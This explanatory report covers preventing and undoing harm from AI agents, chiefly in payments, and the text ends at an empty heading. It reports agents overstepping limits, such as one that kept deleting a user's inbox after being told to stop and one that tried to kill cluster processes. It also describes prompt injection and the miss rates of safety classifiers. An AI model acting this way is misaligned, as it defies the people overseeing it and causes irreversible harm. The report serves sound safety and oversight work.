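# Preventing or reversing harm by AI agents, and who bears the loss

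## What can be done about an AI agent's mistake

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as buying a ticket or deleting a file, with little or no human review of each step. Blocking and reversal are two broad ways to limit the harm from an agent's mistakes. Blocking is any check that can stop an action before it takes effect. Reversal is any remedy that comes afterward, whether it undoes the action or only settles who pays. Payments are a good place to study both, because lawmakers, banks and card networks have long had to decide who bears the loss when money leaves an account by mistake or through someone else's actions. A central US statute, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act, dates from 1978. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for US retail banks, says electronic payments were then about as new as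 purchases by agents are now.

If a user asks an agent to book a refundable hotel room for under $300, the task can go wrong in at least three ways.

- Version A: the agent books a nonrefundable room for $280. The price is within the limit, but this is not the room the user wanted.
- Version B: the agent books a $900 room, which is beyond the authority the user gave it.
- Version C: the agent opens a malicious web page, and text on that page makes it pay a fraudster.

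In versions A and B the hotel has done nothing wrong. It offered a room, accepted a booking with valid card details and will have the room ready. In version C there may be no room, and whoever received the money will try to keep it.

Version A is the awkward case for existing payment systems. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, describes a larger case of the same kind, in which an agent with a $5,000 budget for a family vacation books nonrefundable flights on the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach. The user had authorized every payment and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered, so the user can't complain of theft or a defective product. Sometimes the problem starts with the wording of the request. *Inside agentic commerce* (Reiskind, McWaters and Vale, 2026), an article from the card network Mastercard, gives the example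 of a shopper who asks for blue pants and receives underwear because the agent follows British usage. The hotel user's request had no such ambiguity, since it explicitly asked for a refundable room.

### How an agent pays

A language model by itself only produces text. To act, it needs tools, which are functions that other software runs when the model calls them, such as searching the web, clicking a button in a browser or submitting a payment. In the hotel example, the model reads the user's request and writes a call to a search tool. The software runs the search and returns a list of rooms as text. The model then picks a room and writes a second call with the dates and price, which the software submits to the hotel. Web pages also reach the model as text, alongside the user's request, and the model has no fully reliable way to tell the two apart. Version C depends on this weakness and is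 an example of prompt injection, in which text planted in a page or message makes an agent follow someone else's instructions.

The program also needs a credential that lets it spend. In OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, the user adds a card once. For each approved purchase, the card network then supplies a token, a substitute card number with its own security code and expiration date, so that neither the agent nor the merchant receives the real details, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet With Amex, Mastercard and Visa* (2026). Visa's tokens for OpenAI's agents work only for a specific agent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI plugs Visa into ChatGPT so AI agents can shop and pay*. Fortune (2026) described a different design, PayBox, a MoonPay wallet that the user fills in advance from a bank account or with cryptocurrency and that a Claude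 or ChatGPT agent can then spend from. This limits the possible loss to the wallet's balance. An agent that can log in to the user's bank has no such built-in limit, and CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) reported that banks had detected personal agents active inside customers' accounts.

If the agent pays for the hotel by card, six parties are involved. The user holds the card, and the AI provider builds or operates the agent. The merchant is the hotel, or the booking site if it makes the charge. The merchant's bank is the acquirer, the user's bank is the issuer, and a card network such as Visa or Mastercard connects the two. When the agent submits the card details, the merchant sends a request to the acquirer, which forwards it over the network to the issuer. The issuer checks the account, looks for signs of fraud, and approves or declines the payment.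 If it approves, the money moves from issuer to acquirer to merchant, and the user repays the issuer when the bill comes, or at once if the card is a debit card.

The AI provider is new and stands outside this chain, but its system holds the conversation in which the user asked for a refundable room. The issuer ordinarily receives an amount, a merchant's name and a valid credential, so version A looks like any other hotel booking, and version B may look like a booking at a good hotel. Agents buy at odd hours and in quick succession, as Reiskind and colleagues note, so an issuer's fraud filter may also mistake a legitimate booking for the work of a criminal's bot.

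### From instruction to remedy

An agent's action passes through five stages, and different remedies are available at each.

| Stage | In the hotel errand | What can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The user asks for a refundable room under $300 | Spending limits; a signed record of the request |
| Proposed action | The agent picks a room and fills in the booking | An approval prompt; automatic checks on the booking |
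| Execution | The issuer approves the payment and the hotel confirms | A last chance to block, if the issuer or network declines |
| Discovery | The user learns what the agent did | Receipts, alerts and logs, which shorten the delay |
| Remedy | The user asks for the money back | Reversal in any of its forms |

When a person books a room by hand, the first three stages happen within a few minutes, and the same person sees them all. An agent separates these stages. The Consumer Bankers Association describes the user's authorization as prospective and conditional: the user sets the terms in advance, the agent buys when it finds something that seems to meet them, and the user may hear of the purchase only afterward. The association contrasts this with autopay, which also pays without anyone watching but follows a fixed rule, such as paying the electric bill on the 15th, and makes no choices.

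A long time can pass before the user discovers an agent's mistake. A $900 charge may trigger an alert on the user's phone the same evening, but the user in version A may not notice anything wrong until plans change three weeks later and the hotel refuses to cancel. In version C, the user might find out at the hotel's front desk. Delay costs money in each case, because the hotel has less time to resell the room or a fraudster has more time to move the funds out of reach.

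### Restoration, compensation and loss shifting

Restoration means putting things back as they were before the action. If an agent mistakenly makes a $280 hotel booking, the hotel can cancel it, refund the money and put the room back on sale. If another guest takes the room, nobody has lost more than a little time. For files, restoration is often a rollback, which returns a system to an earlier recorded state. If an agent overwrites a small firm's ledger, for example, the firm can recover the previous night's copy and re-enter the morning's transactions.

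Compensation makes up for a loss, with money or a second action, without restoring the earlier state. The hotel might keep the $280 and give the user a credit toward another stay. If the firm kept no copy of its ledger, the bookkeeper can rebuild it from paper invoices. The new figures may match the old ones, but the original file is gone and the bookkeeper has spent three days rebuilding it.

Loss shifting moves a loss from one party to another without making it smaller. A chargeback, which returns a card payment through the network after the issuer disputes it, can work this way. If the hotel has held the room and turned other guests away, a successful chargeback moves the $280 loss from the user to the hotel. A contract that obliges the AI provider to pay the bookkeeper for rebuilding the ledger also shifts the loss, but the work still takes three days.

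A single payment can belong under two of these headings. An AI provider that sends the user $280 as a gesture of goodwill both compensates the user and takes over the loss. The user sees the same $280 credit whether the hotel has resold the room or still has it empty. The merchant may therefore still have lost money after the user is refunded, so a count of refunds does not measure how much harm has been undone. In version C, unless someone recovers the money from the fraudster, a refund to the user only determines which honest party bears the loss.

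Shifting losses can still help, though mostly by preventing future ones. Wagman cites the card industry's move to chip cards, when the networks made whichever party had not adopted the chip bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. The rule recovered nothing from counterfeiters, but it gave merchants and banks a strong reason to upgrade.

The businesses involved do not yet agree on who bears the loss when an AI agent makes a mistake. Kahn (2026), in *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them*, reported on an industry panel where Courtney Robinson of the open-finance company Akoya called liability "wide open" and said that companies were negotiating it one deal at a time. Ben Leventhal, who runs a restaurant rewards company, expected merchants to carry the fraud risk in the meantime, as they do now in most online card sales. Matt Maher, founder of a technology research firm,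 thought customers would demand refunds from merchants even where the merchants' terms protected them. If an agent bought him an unwanted blazer from the Gap, he said, he would complain to the Gap and expect his money back. Collins (2026) reported in *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers* that large US banks had warned customers that they would bear the loss themselves if an agent errs or a hacker takes it over. Whether the law supports the banks depends on tests of authority that differ between statutes.

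### How far agents buy and pay in late 2026

AI agents make very few purchases. Stripe, a large payment processor, recorded $20 million in orders from agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday 2026, according to New York Times reporting cited in *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026). Stripe processed $40 billion in total payments over the same days a year earlier, so the agents' share was about 0.05%. *Top AI execs dissect the great uneven adoption* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites low figures from two other firms. The payments company Adyen put agents at less than 0.5% of the transactions it handled that weekend, and the fraud-prevention firm Accertify found that agents placed orders at 55% of the online retailers in its sample but made well under 1% of purchases.

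Most of the much larger figures in circulation do not measure purchases made by AI agents. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reported that AI traffic to retail sites rose 91% in a year. Such traffic generally consists of people who click through from a chatbot and then do the buying themselves.

Agents' orders are still growing fast from a tiny base. *Agentic BFCM* (2026), which draws on the merchant network of the fraud-prevention company Forter, put agents' orders over the holiday weekend at 197 times their level in the 2025 peak season. Meta's assistant Muse, introduced only in September, placed 53% of agent orders in the last full week of November. Muse fills in forms on a store's ordinary web pages as a shopper would, and 80% of agent orders that week were placed this way. The other 20% went through commerce protocols, in which the store gives the agent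 direct access to its checkout. In early September, the proportions were nearly the reverse.

The hotel errand is fairly typical of what people delegate. Flights, travel and lodging made up over 40% of agents' spending through Stripe in early and mid-November, before the sales began, according to FinWave Japan's *Stripe、BFCMのAIエージェント購買額は9月1日比115倍 小売・旅行が中心* (2026). Version B's $900 is also plausible. Forter found that agents' travel orders averaged $509, and that about one in ten agent orders across all categories exceeded $500.

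Shoppers are more willing to take an agent's advice than to let it spend their money. *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reported that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, while 23% trusted it to handle transactions. In a survey of 25,590 consumers by the consultancy Accenture, which Lichtenberg also cites, only 9% were open to fully autonomous shopping. Merchants have also had doubts. OpenAI closed an earlier feature, Instant Checkout, in March 2026 after few merchants joined, partly because of a 4% fee on each sale (Quartz, 2026). *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) notes that some retailers ban agents.

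OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) limits the service at first to US subscribers on the Pro plan and requires a security check for every purchase. The user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a fingerprint or a face scan. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases* (2026), a Reuters story, reported that OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within set parameters such as a spending limit, a category or a period of time. A user who reviews the booking in version A might spot the word "nonrefundable" if the screen shows the cancellation terms, whereas a $300 spending limit would allow the same $280 room.

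## Blocking an action before it happens

A spending limit and an approval screen can both block an action, but they stop different mistakes, because a limit blocks only amounts above a cap and an approval screen depends on a person reading it. Other checks include withholding a permission, reviewing the action automatically, delaying it, and having the bank screen the payment. The table shows how well each would work against the three hotel mistakes.

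| Check | Who sets it | Information it uses | A: $280, nonrefundable | B: $900 | C: fraudster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld permission | User or AI provider | The kind of action | Stops it, along with every other booking | Same | Same |
| Hard limit | User, AI provider or card network | Amount, merchant, category, time | No | Yes, with a $300 cap | Only if the payee or amount breaks a limit |
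| Human approval | AI provider designs the prompt; user decides | Whatever the screen shows | If the screen shows the terms | Probably | If the payee looks wrong |
| Automatic classifier | Mostly the AI provider | The request and the proposed action, sometimes more | If the terms reach the classifier | Probably | Often |
| Delay | AI provider or bank | None of its own; it gives other checks time | If someone reads the terms in time | If the user sees an alert | If someone spots the fraud in time |
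| Fraud screening | Issuer | Amount, merchant, account history | No | Unlikely | Sometimes |

### How the checks work

Withholding a permission is the bluntest method. An agent with a search tool but no payment tool can list hotel rooms but can't pay for one. This prevents all three mistakes, but the user has to make the booking by hand.

Hard limits let the agent act within bounds. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a briefing from a US law firm, recommends limits on transaction type, amount, merchant or category, and timing. According to the briefing, Visa already requires companies that offer agent payments to enforce controls that match what the user delegated. A $300 cap always stops version B but does not stop version A. Fixed rules for other kinds of agents have similar gaps. In Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, permission rules match commands, file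 paths and web domains. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) points out that no such rule can express "never commit secrets," because that depends on what a file contains.

An approval prompt pauses the agent until the user agrees, and the user can catch only what the screen reveals.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic classifier, a second AI model that reviews riskier actions in the user's place before they run. A fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and a slower second stage reasons about the flagged cases. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations and the contents of pages and files to keep the agent's arguments and planted text from swaying the decision. In the hotel errand, the classifier could therefore miss that the booking is nonrefundable, if the proposed action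 contains only a room code and a price and that term appears only on the web page.

Delaying an action can give another check better information for deciding whether to block it. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for coding agents that saves a snapshot of the workspace, runs each command in a sealed environment and records what changed. A second model then reviews the changes, and the system restores the snapshot if that model objects. In one example, the same routine cleanup command deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another. On 102 tasks with harm hidden in this way, the system cut harmful outcomes to 7.8%, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems, and it wrongly stopped 1.0% of matching harmless tasks. The method works because the sealed environment has no network connection. A payment order has to leave the machine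 to have any effect, so a payment service can only hold it for a while and rely on the user to read the alert.

The issuer's fraud screening comes last. *The Smart Approval Advantage* (2026), by the financial research firm Datos Insights, recommends that issuers weigh a customer's history, trust in the merchant and recurring payment patterns. These help identify payments the customer did not intend to make at all. They don't help with version A, but the issuer has a better chance of stopping version C, particularly if other customers have already reported the payee.

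### The case for prevention first

One reason to put prevention first is that some harm cannot be undone. A bank may recover a payment, but nobody can take back a confidential file once a stranger has read it. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) observe in *POLAR* that one irreversible mistake can wipe out hours of correct work, and that the agent cannot repair it by reasoning further. Restoring the agent to an earlier state may not help much either. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to annotate 95 failed runs, most of them attempts by teams of agents to answer research questions. Restoring the agents would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56, the agents would have followed the same faulty plan or policy again.

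Remedies also depend on somebody noticing the harm. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from a set of invoices. Planted text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into the report and send it to the auditor. The user expected the auditor to receive a report, so has no reason to suspect a problem. The suppliers are even less likely to find out. Agents are poor at catching such errors themselves. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, evidence against the error turned up before the failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it.

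Agents can also do damage faster than people can respond. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an internal case in which Claude tried to kill processes across about 2,000 units of a computing cluster and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. The classifier stopped the commands before they ran, whereas someone reading the log ten minutes later would have been too late to prevent most of the damage.

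The arguments for blocking an action before it happens are strongest for deletions, leaks and payments that the recipient can quickly transfer elsewhere. They are weak for a hotel booking with free cancellation, because the user can easily undo a mistake. They also depend on the check working and not blocking too many harmless actions.

### Misses and false alarms

A check can fail by letting a harmful action through (a miss) or by stopping a harmless one (a false alarm). A stricter check usually has fewer misses and more false alarms. In Anthropic's tests, the fast first stage of the Claude Code classifier missed 6.6% of harmful actions and stopped 8.5% of harmless ones. Adding the second stage cut false alarms to 0.4% of harmless actions but raised misses to 17% of harmful ones.

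When harmful actions are rare, most alarms can be false even at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. With a 17% miss rate, the classifier stops about 8 of the 10. It also stops 0.4% of the 9,990 harmless actions, or about 40. About 40 of the 48 alarms, or 83%, are therefore false.

In general, if *p* is the share of actions that are harmful, *m* the miss rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are false is:

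*f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *m*)*p*]

If one action in 100 were harmful, only about a third of the same classifier's alarms would be false. At roughly one in 200, there would be as many false alarms as correct ones. If one in 1,000 were harmful, the first stage alone would catch nine of the ten harmful actions in 10,000 and raise about 850 false alarms.

The damage from a false alarm depends on what happens after the block. In auto mode, the agent usually finds another way to do the task, and the user has to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. But a shopper whose card is wrongly declined at the checkout may leave without buying.

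### What it costs to stop harmless actions

Card issuers have known for years that fraud screening also blocks legitimate payments. Javelin's *False-Positive Card Declines Push Consumers to Abandon Issuers and Merchants* (2015) drew attention to the problem, and Digital Transactions' *Lost Sales From Unfounded Rejections Dwarfs Actual Fraud Losses, Report Says* gave the figures. In one year, some 33 million US adults, about 15% of cardholders, had a payment declined because it was wrongly suspected of fraud. Merchants lost $118 billion in sales that way, compared with $9 billion in actual card fraud. The comparison makes screening look worse than it is, because a merchant loses only its profit on a declined sale, and fraud would have been higher if issuers had declined nothing.

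Newer estimates are larger but not much more reliable. Datos Insights estimates that false declines cost $213 billion worldwide in 2025 and expects that figure to reach $297 billion by 2029. It also notes that many cardholders simply use another card, so the first issuer loses business but the merchant still makes the sale. The payment technology company BPC, in a release carried by The Green Sheet (2026), said that banks watch their fraud losses closely but rarely measure the cost of false declines. Visa, citing a 2026 report on merchants worldwide, says that false positives are still rising even though fraud has fallen for two straight years.

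Checks inside an agent can also interfere with useful work. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) tested models that remove the permissions a task does not seem to need. One model removed at least one necessary permission in 21% of tasks, and another in 11%. Kang and colleagues tried a gate that refuses any action without a known way to reverse it. Average task scores rose in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and task area. With the gate, weaker models' scores improved on airline bookings, but one stronger model's score on retail tasks fell from 0.38 to 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. Goodwin expects that making users of shopping agents review the terms before every purchase would reduce the risk but make the product less attractive.

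### Approval fatigue

Claude Code users approve nearly all permission prompts, with a rate of 93% in Anthropic's first account and 97% in a later one. The high rate is weak evidence of carelessness on its own, since most commands are safe. Users do push back on some requests, rejecting 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

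Anthropic also measured attention directly by hiring 1,053 paid testers to do coding work in a test environment and replacing one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused the command 13.6% of the time, while the auto mode classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic sells the classifier, so it has an interest in the result. The testers also had no code of their own to lose, so they may have been more careless than a developer with a live database. The decline within sessions is harder to dismiss, with testers catching about 17% of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

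Some users stop reading prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of those, the user let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed too little for anyone to make an informed choice.

A better approval prompt helps people reject unsafe requests, but it slows them down. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to make 960 approval decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. With an ordinary prompt, participants approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Showing them the user's original instruction and a full log of the agent's earlier steps reduced this to 32.5%. A display that linked the relevant steps and stated their combined effect reduced it to 24%, although the difference between the log and this display could be due to chance. With the linked display, the typical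 decision took 33 seconds instead of 16, and participants approved slightly fewer of the legitimate requests. Because half the requests were unsafe, participants also had more reason to stay alert than a shopper who sees one bad booking in several hundred.

In Yan's experiment, which is closer to everyday shopping, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond the assigned task, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to decide on every action allowed 40% of the overreaching ones. Another group first set standing rules of "allow," "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. It is unclear why the group with rules approved more, and the comparison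 was not fully randomized because Yan recruited part of that group separately. Some of the approvals were probably deliberate. Of the participants who had to decide on every action, 88% let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would welcome.

One response is to ask for human approval less often. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a human reviewer. Software is then needed to identify those actions.

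### How well automatic checks perform

An automatic check can remove most of the interruptions that manual approval of an agent's actions would cause. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by OpenAI's coding agent Codex inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what the agent can change. Each of the other 720 would have interrupted a user under manual approval. A reviewing model approved 713 of them and refused 7. The agent found a safer route after four of the refusals and stopped to ask after the other three.

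Tests of how much harm gets through have produced very different results. The companies used synthetic examples and actions from their own staff's sessions. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 128 requests written to be ambiguous, such as one to cancel an old computing job when several similar jobs were running. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reused those requests to test newer versions of Claude Code and Codex and a third agent, Qwen Code.

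| Test | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 52 real overeager actions; 10,000 ordinary ones | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic: 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | 5.7% | not measured |
| Trębacz and colleagues: synthetic overeager actions; real requests to leave the sandbox | 9.7% | 0.9% |
| Ji and colleagues: 253 actions on ambiguous requests, Claude Code only | 81.0% | 19.8% |
| Yang and colleagues: 360 actions on the same requests, three products | 54–93% | 10–37% |

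The 17% and the 81% are compatible because Ji and colleagues deliberately put permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and they describe their test as a measure of difficult cases, not normal use. The 17% is also uncertain. It comes from about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic calls the classifier a substantial improvement for people who would otherwise let the agent run unchecked, but arguably a step backward for those who review every action carefully.

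Anthropic has also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### Errors that look legitimate

The misses on ambiguous requests mostly come from unstated limits. Of the 143 forbidden actions that Yang and colleagues recorded, 132 broke a limit that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files but does not say that they mean only their own. A more capable checking model did not reduce misses in Codex or Qwen Code.

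The three products did much better when the researchers added the limits to the requests. They missed between 8% and 26% of the same forbidden actions, and false alarms fell to 2–3%. The agents also behaved better, proposing no forbidden actions in 384 new runs with the limits stated. However, the researchers took these limits from the test's answer key, and few users could write such a complete list in advance.

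The hotel user in version A did state the limit, but the check may lack the facts about the room. Yang and colleagues tested a similar case, in which an agent cancels a computing job. The agent may give only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in earlier search results. Checkers that had the stated limits missed 60% of the forbidden cancellations without those results and 4% with them. A check on hotel bookings would likewise need the cancellation terms as well as the room number and price.

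Some errors begin long before the action under review. In the failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the error typically began about 18% of the way through. If an agent misreads the travel dates at the start, its search, choice of flight and payment will be consistent with one another but for the wrong weekend.

Goodwin describes a purchase that would get past most of these checks. An agent books a connecting flight that meets every specification the user selected but leaves one hour to clear customs, recheck the bags and reach the next gate. The price is within the limit, the merchant is real, and a user in a hurry could easily approve it.

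## What it takes to undo an action

A traveler who notices the one-hour connection that evening will want to undo the booking, but a cancel button may not be enough. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets out three requirements for exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, either in a version history or in a copy made before the action. The agent must already be able to restore that state without another person's help. No outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. The table applies these requirements to four actions.

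| Action | Does a record of the earlier state exist? | Can the agent put it back? | Is the change still private? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a private file | Yes, if a copy survives elsewhere | Usually | Yes |
| Sending an email | Yes | No, the message is in someone else's inbox | No |
| Publishing a password | Yes | It can take the page down | No, or nobody can tell |
| Paying a merchant | Yes, at both banks | No, the merchant or a bank has to return the money | No |

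Only the deleted file can meet all three requirements. An email sender can send a correction, but the recipient has still read the first message. Taking down a page that exposed a password doesn't make the password secret again, so the owner has to change it. Changing it makes the leaked password useless, but there is no equivalent remedy for a leaked medical record.

Payments are well documented, but the payer cannot take the money back from the merchant's account. By this strict test, a prompt refund from a hotel that resells the room counts as compensation rather than reversal because it needs the hotel's cooperation, even though everyone may end up where they started. A chargeback also counts as compensation.

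### Snapshots and logs

A snapshot is a copy of a system's entire state at one moment. Restoring one is simple and reliable, but it also discards any good work that people have done since.

Waghmare and Sufi tested ways to undo an agent's edit to a small text file after someone else had also edited it. Restoring the whole snapshot erased the other person's work in all eight trials. A more cautious method restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent's edit, which protected the later work but left the agent's mistake in place. A three-way merge worked best. It compares the saved copy, the agent's version and the current version, and removes only the agent's changes. It succeeded in all four trials where the two edits were in different paragraphs. When both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged.

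Databases have the same problem. If an agent creates a table and a colleague adds a row to it, deleting the table removes the colleague's row too. The database then looks as it did before the agent acted, so a simple before-and-after comparison would show a perfect recovery.

A transaction log gives finer control than a snapshot. The database records every change in order, such as a price going from $90 to $60 at 3:04 p.m. To return to 3:00 p.m., software can start from an older snapshot and replay the logged changes up to that time. Neon, which supplies databases to the coding platform Replit, typically keeps up to seven days of this history. When a developer previews an earlier version of an app, Neon creates a branch, a separate view of the database as it stood at the time of that version, and connects the preview to it. The developer can view and change the branch without affecting the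 live data.

Small technical details can determine whether a record exists at all. Waghmare and Sufi closed browser tabs containing unsaved text and then reopened them. Text in a plain form box came back in the versions of Chromium and Firefox they tested, but not in Safari. Text in an editor with formatting did not come back in any of the three. Closing a tab may therefore be harmless or destroy an hour's writing, and an agent can't tell which from the name of the action.

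### Compensating actions

Snapshots and logs do not help once an action reaches another company's systems. An airline will not let a customer's agent rewrite its reservations database, so the agent has to offset a booking with a second action, such as a cancellation.

Database researchers have developed a general method for undoing actions. Long transactions can tie up a database and delay shorter ones, so Garcia-Molina and Salem, in *Sagas* (1987), proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of small ones, each of which takes effect on its own. If one fails, the system runs compensating transactions to make up for those already completed.

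Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, adapted the method to AI agents. Their example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne that needs five bookings. If *T*₁ is the first booking and *C*₁ its cancellation, and so on, a failure at the third booking would go as follows:

1. The system defines a cancellation for every booking in advance. As it books, it saves the confirmation numbers, cancellation policies and deadlines.
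2. It books the flight to Berlin (*T*₁) and the Berlin hotel (*T*₂).
3. It tries to book the train to Cologne (*T*₃) and fails.
4. It cancels the hotel (*C*₂) and then the flight (*C*₁).
5. It looks for a new plan within the budget.

If step *j* fails, the system runs the compensating actions *C*ⱼ₋₁, …, *C*₂, *C*₁ in that order. It works backward because later bookings often depend on earlier ones, as hotel dates depend on the flight. SagaLLM also records these dependencies so it can work out which bookings a problem affects.

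A saga rarely undoes everything. If the airline keeps $150 and the hotel keeps $60, the user has no trip and is $210 poorer. Each booking also takes effect immediately, so another guest may have missed out on the room before the cancellation. If the deadline for free cancellation has passed, the compensating action may cost as much as the mistake.

Something also has to trigger the cancellations in a saga. In version A of the hotel errand, the search, the booking and the payment all succeed, so nothing is cancelled. The system would need a separate check that compares the room with the request. SagaLLM includes such checks, and Chang and Geng's experiments mainly concern them. In one, a delayed flight disrupted a family's Thanksgiving plans. Claude 3.7, working alone, revised the schedule so that the host left the house while the turkey was in the oven, against an explicit instruction. These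 were planning exercises, so they don't show how often an airline or hotel would accept the cancellations.

### How a retry can pay twice

Agent software often saves checkpoints of the agent's own progress so that it can resume after a crash. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains how restoring a checkpoint can duplicate a payment. A user asks an agent to send Bob $500. The agent makes up a reference number and the bank sends the money, but then the agent crashes. The software restores a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent has no memory of paying Bob, so it sends him another $500.

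Ordinary programs avoid making the same payment twice by retrying with the same reference number, which lets the bank recognize the duplicate. A language model writes the request again from scratch and may produce a new number, so the bank treats it as a new payment. Setting the model to its least random mode does not reliably prevent this, because small rounding differences in the hardware can still change its output.

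In tests with a simulated bank, the agent paid twice in all 10 runs restored from a checkpoint and in none of the 10 runs without a restore. The experiment was small and used one model, and the researchers placed the checkpoint just before the payment. But they also found user reports of related problems in 12 widely used agent frameworks, including resent emails and repeated charges.

Restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint can also weaken a blocking check. If the agent has already used a manager's one-time approval, the checkpoint may still contain that approval, and a server that checks only whether it is genuine will accept it again. In the same study, a server that kept its own list of used approvals rejected every reuse.

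Zheng and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible actions outside the state that the software restores. After a restore, a second model would compare each new request with the log. If the agent tried to send Bob the same $500 again, it would receive the recorded result of the first payment and no money would move. If the payee or amount were different, the system would stop and require an explicit decision to go ahead. They had not built this system, and the second model could make mistakes, for instance by treating a second $500 payment that the user really does owe Bob as a repeat of the first. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) provides a machine-checked specification of what should happen when an agent resumes, and uses it to test five frameworks.

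### Judging actions after they happen

Undo could also let people review an agent's work after it acts instead of before. Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) made an early proposal of this kind in *GoEx*. They argued that people often find it easier to judge the result of an action than to check a proposed command or piece of code, so in many cases an agent should act first and let the user review the outcome and reverse it if necessary.

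The first of the proposal's two parts is an undo for as many actions as possible. If the agent posts a message on the workplace chat service Slack, the undo deletes it. If the agent deletes an email, the software keeps a local copy so that it can restore the email. Saving every earlier state would take a lot of storage, so the system can group actions and save the state only between groups.

The other part, damage confinement, covers actions that can't be undone, such as sending an email. The user limits what the agent can do, for example by letting it read email but not send any. Patil and colleagues note that a user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not want the agent to have access to a bank account. Damage confinement is a form of blocking, so even this early argument for reversal relied on blocking for the actions that matter most.

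Reviewing results has an advantage over reviewing proposals because the user can see what the agent did instead of guessing from a line of code. But the user has to look in time. Deleting a Slack message achieves little if everyone has read it. People who count on an undo may also take less care over what they delegate. Even when an error is spotted, it may not be fixed. In 31% of the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues studied, an agent or a tool flagged a problem, but no response removed the faulty state.

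Much of the later research has used rollback to help agents finish tasks. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) lists several systems that return an agent to an earlier point and let it try again. In the paper's own system, a reviewing model checks whether the current attempt is still promising. If not, the system restores the latest checkpoint that removes the obstacle and gives the agent notes on what went wrong. The notes leave out claims about the current state, which the rollback may have made false. The method raised average success rates by up to 6.57 percentage points on three benchmarks. It needs an environment whose states the software can save and restore, so it can't be used on a merchant's bank account.

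Rollback of any kind is still rare in the research literature. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep information from one session to the next. Only 27 offered any rollback mechanism, compared with 269 that dealt with retrieving stored information, and none reported how often recovery succeeded or what it cost. The mechanisms in those 27 range from correcting a fact in an agent's memory to undoing a payment, and Ding and colleagues consider the latter kind rarer still. The survey is not exhaustive, but many of its searches targeted rollback and other neglected topics, so it probably did not miss a large body of work.

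### Sorting actions by how reversible they are

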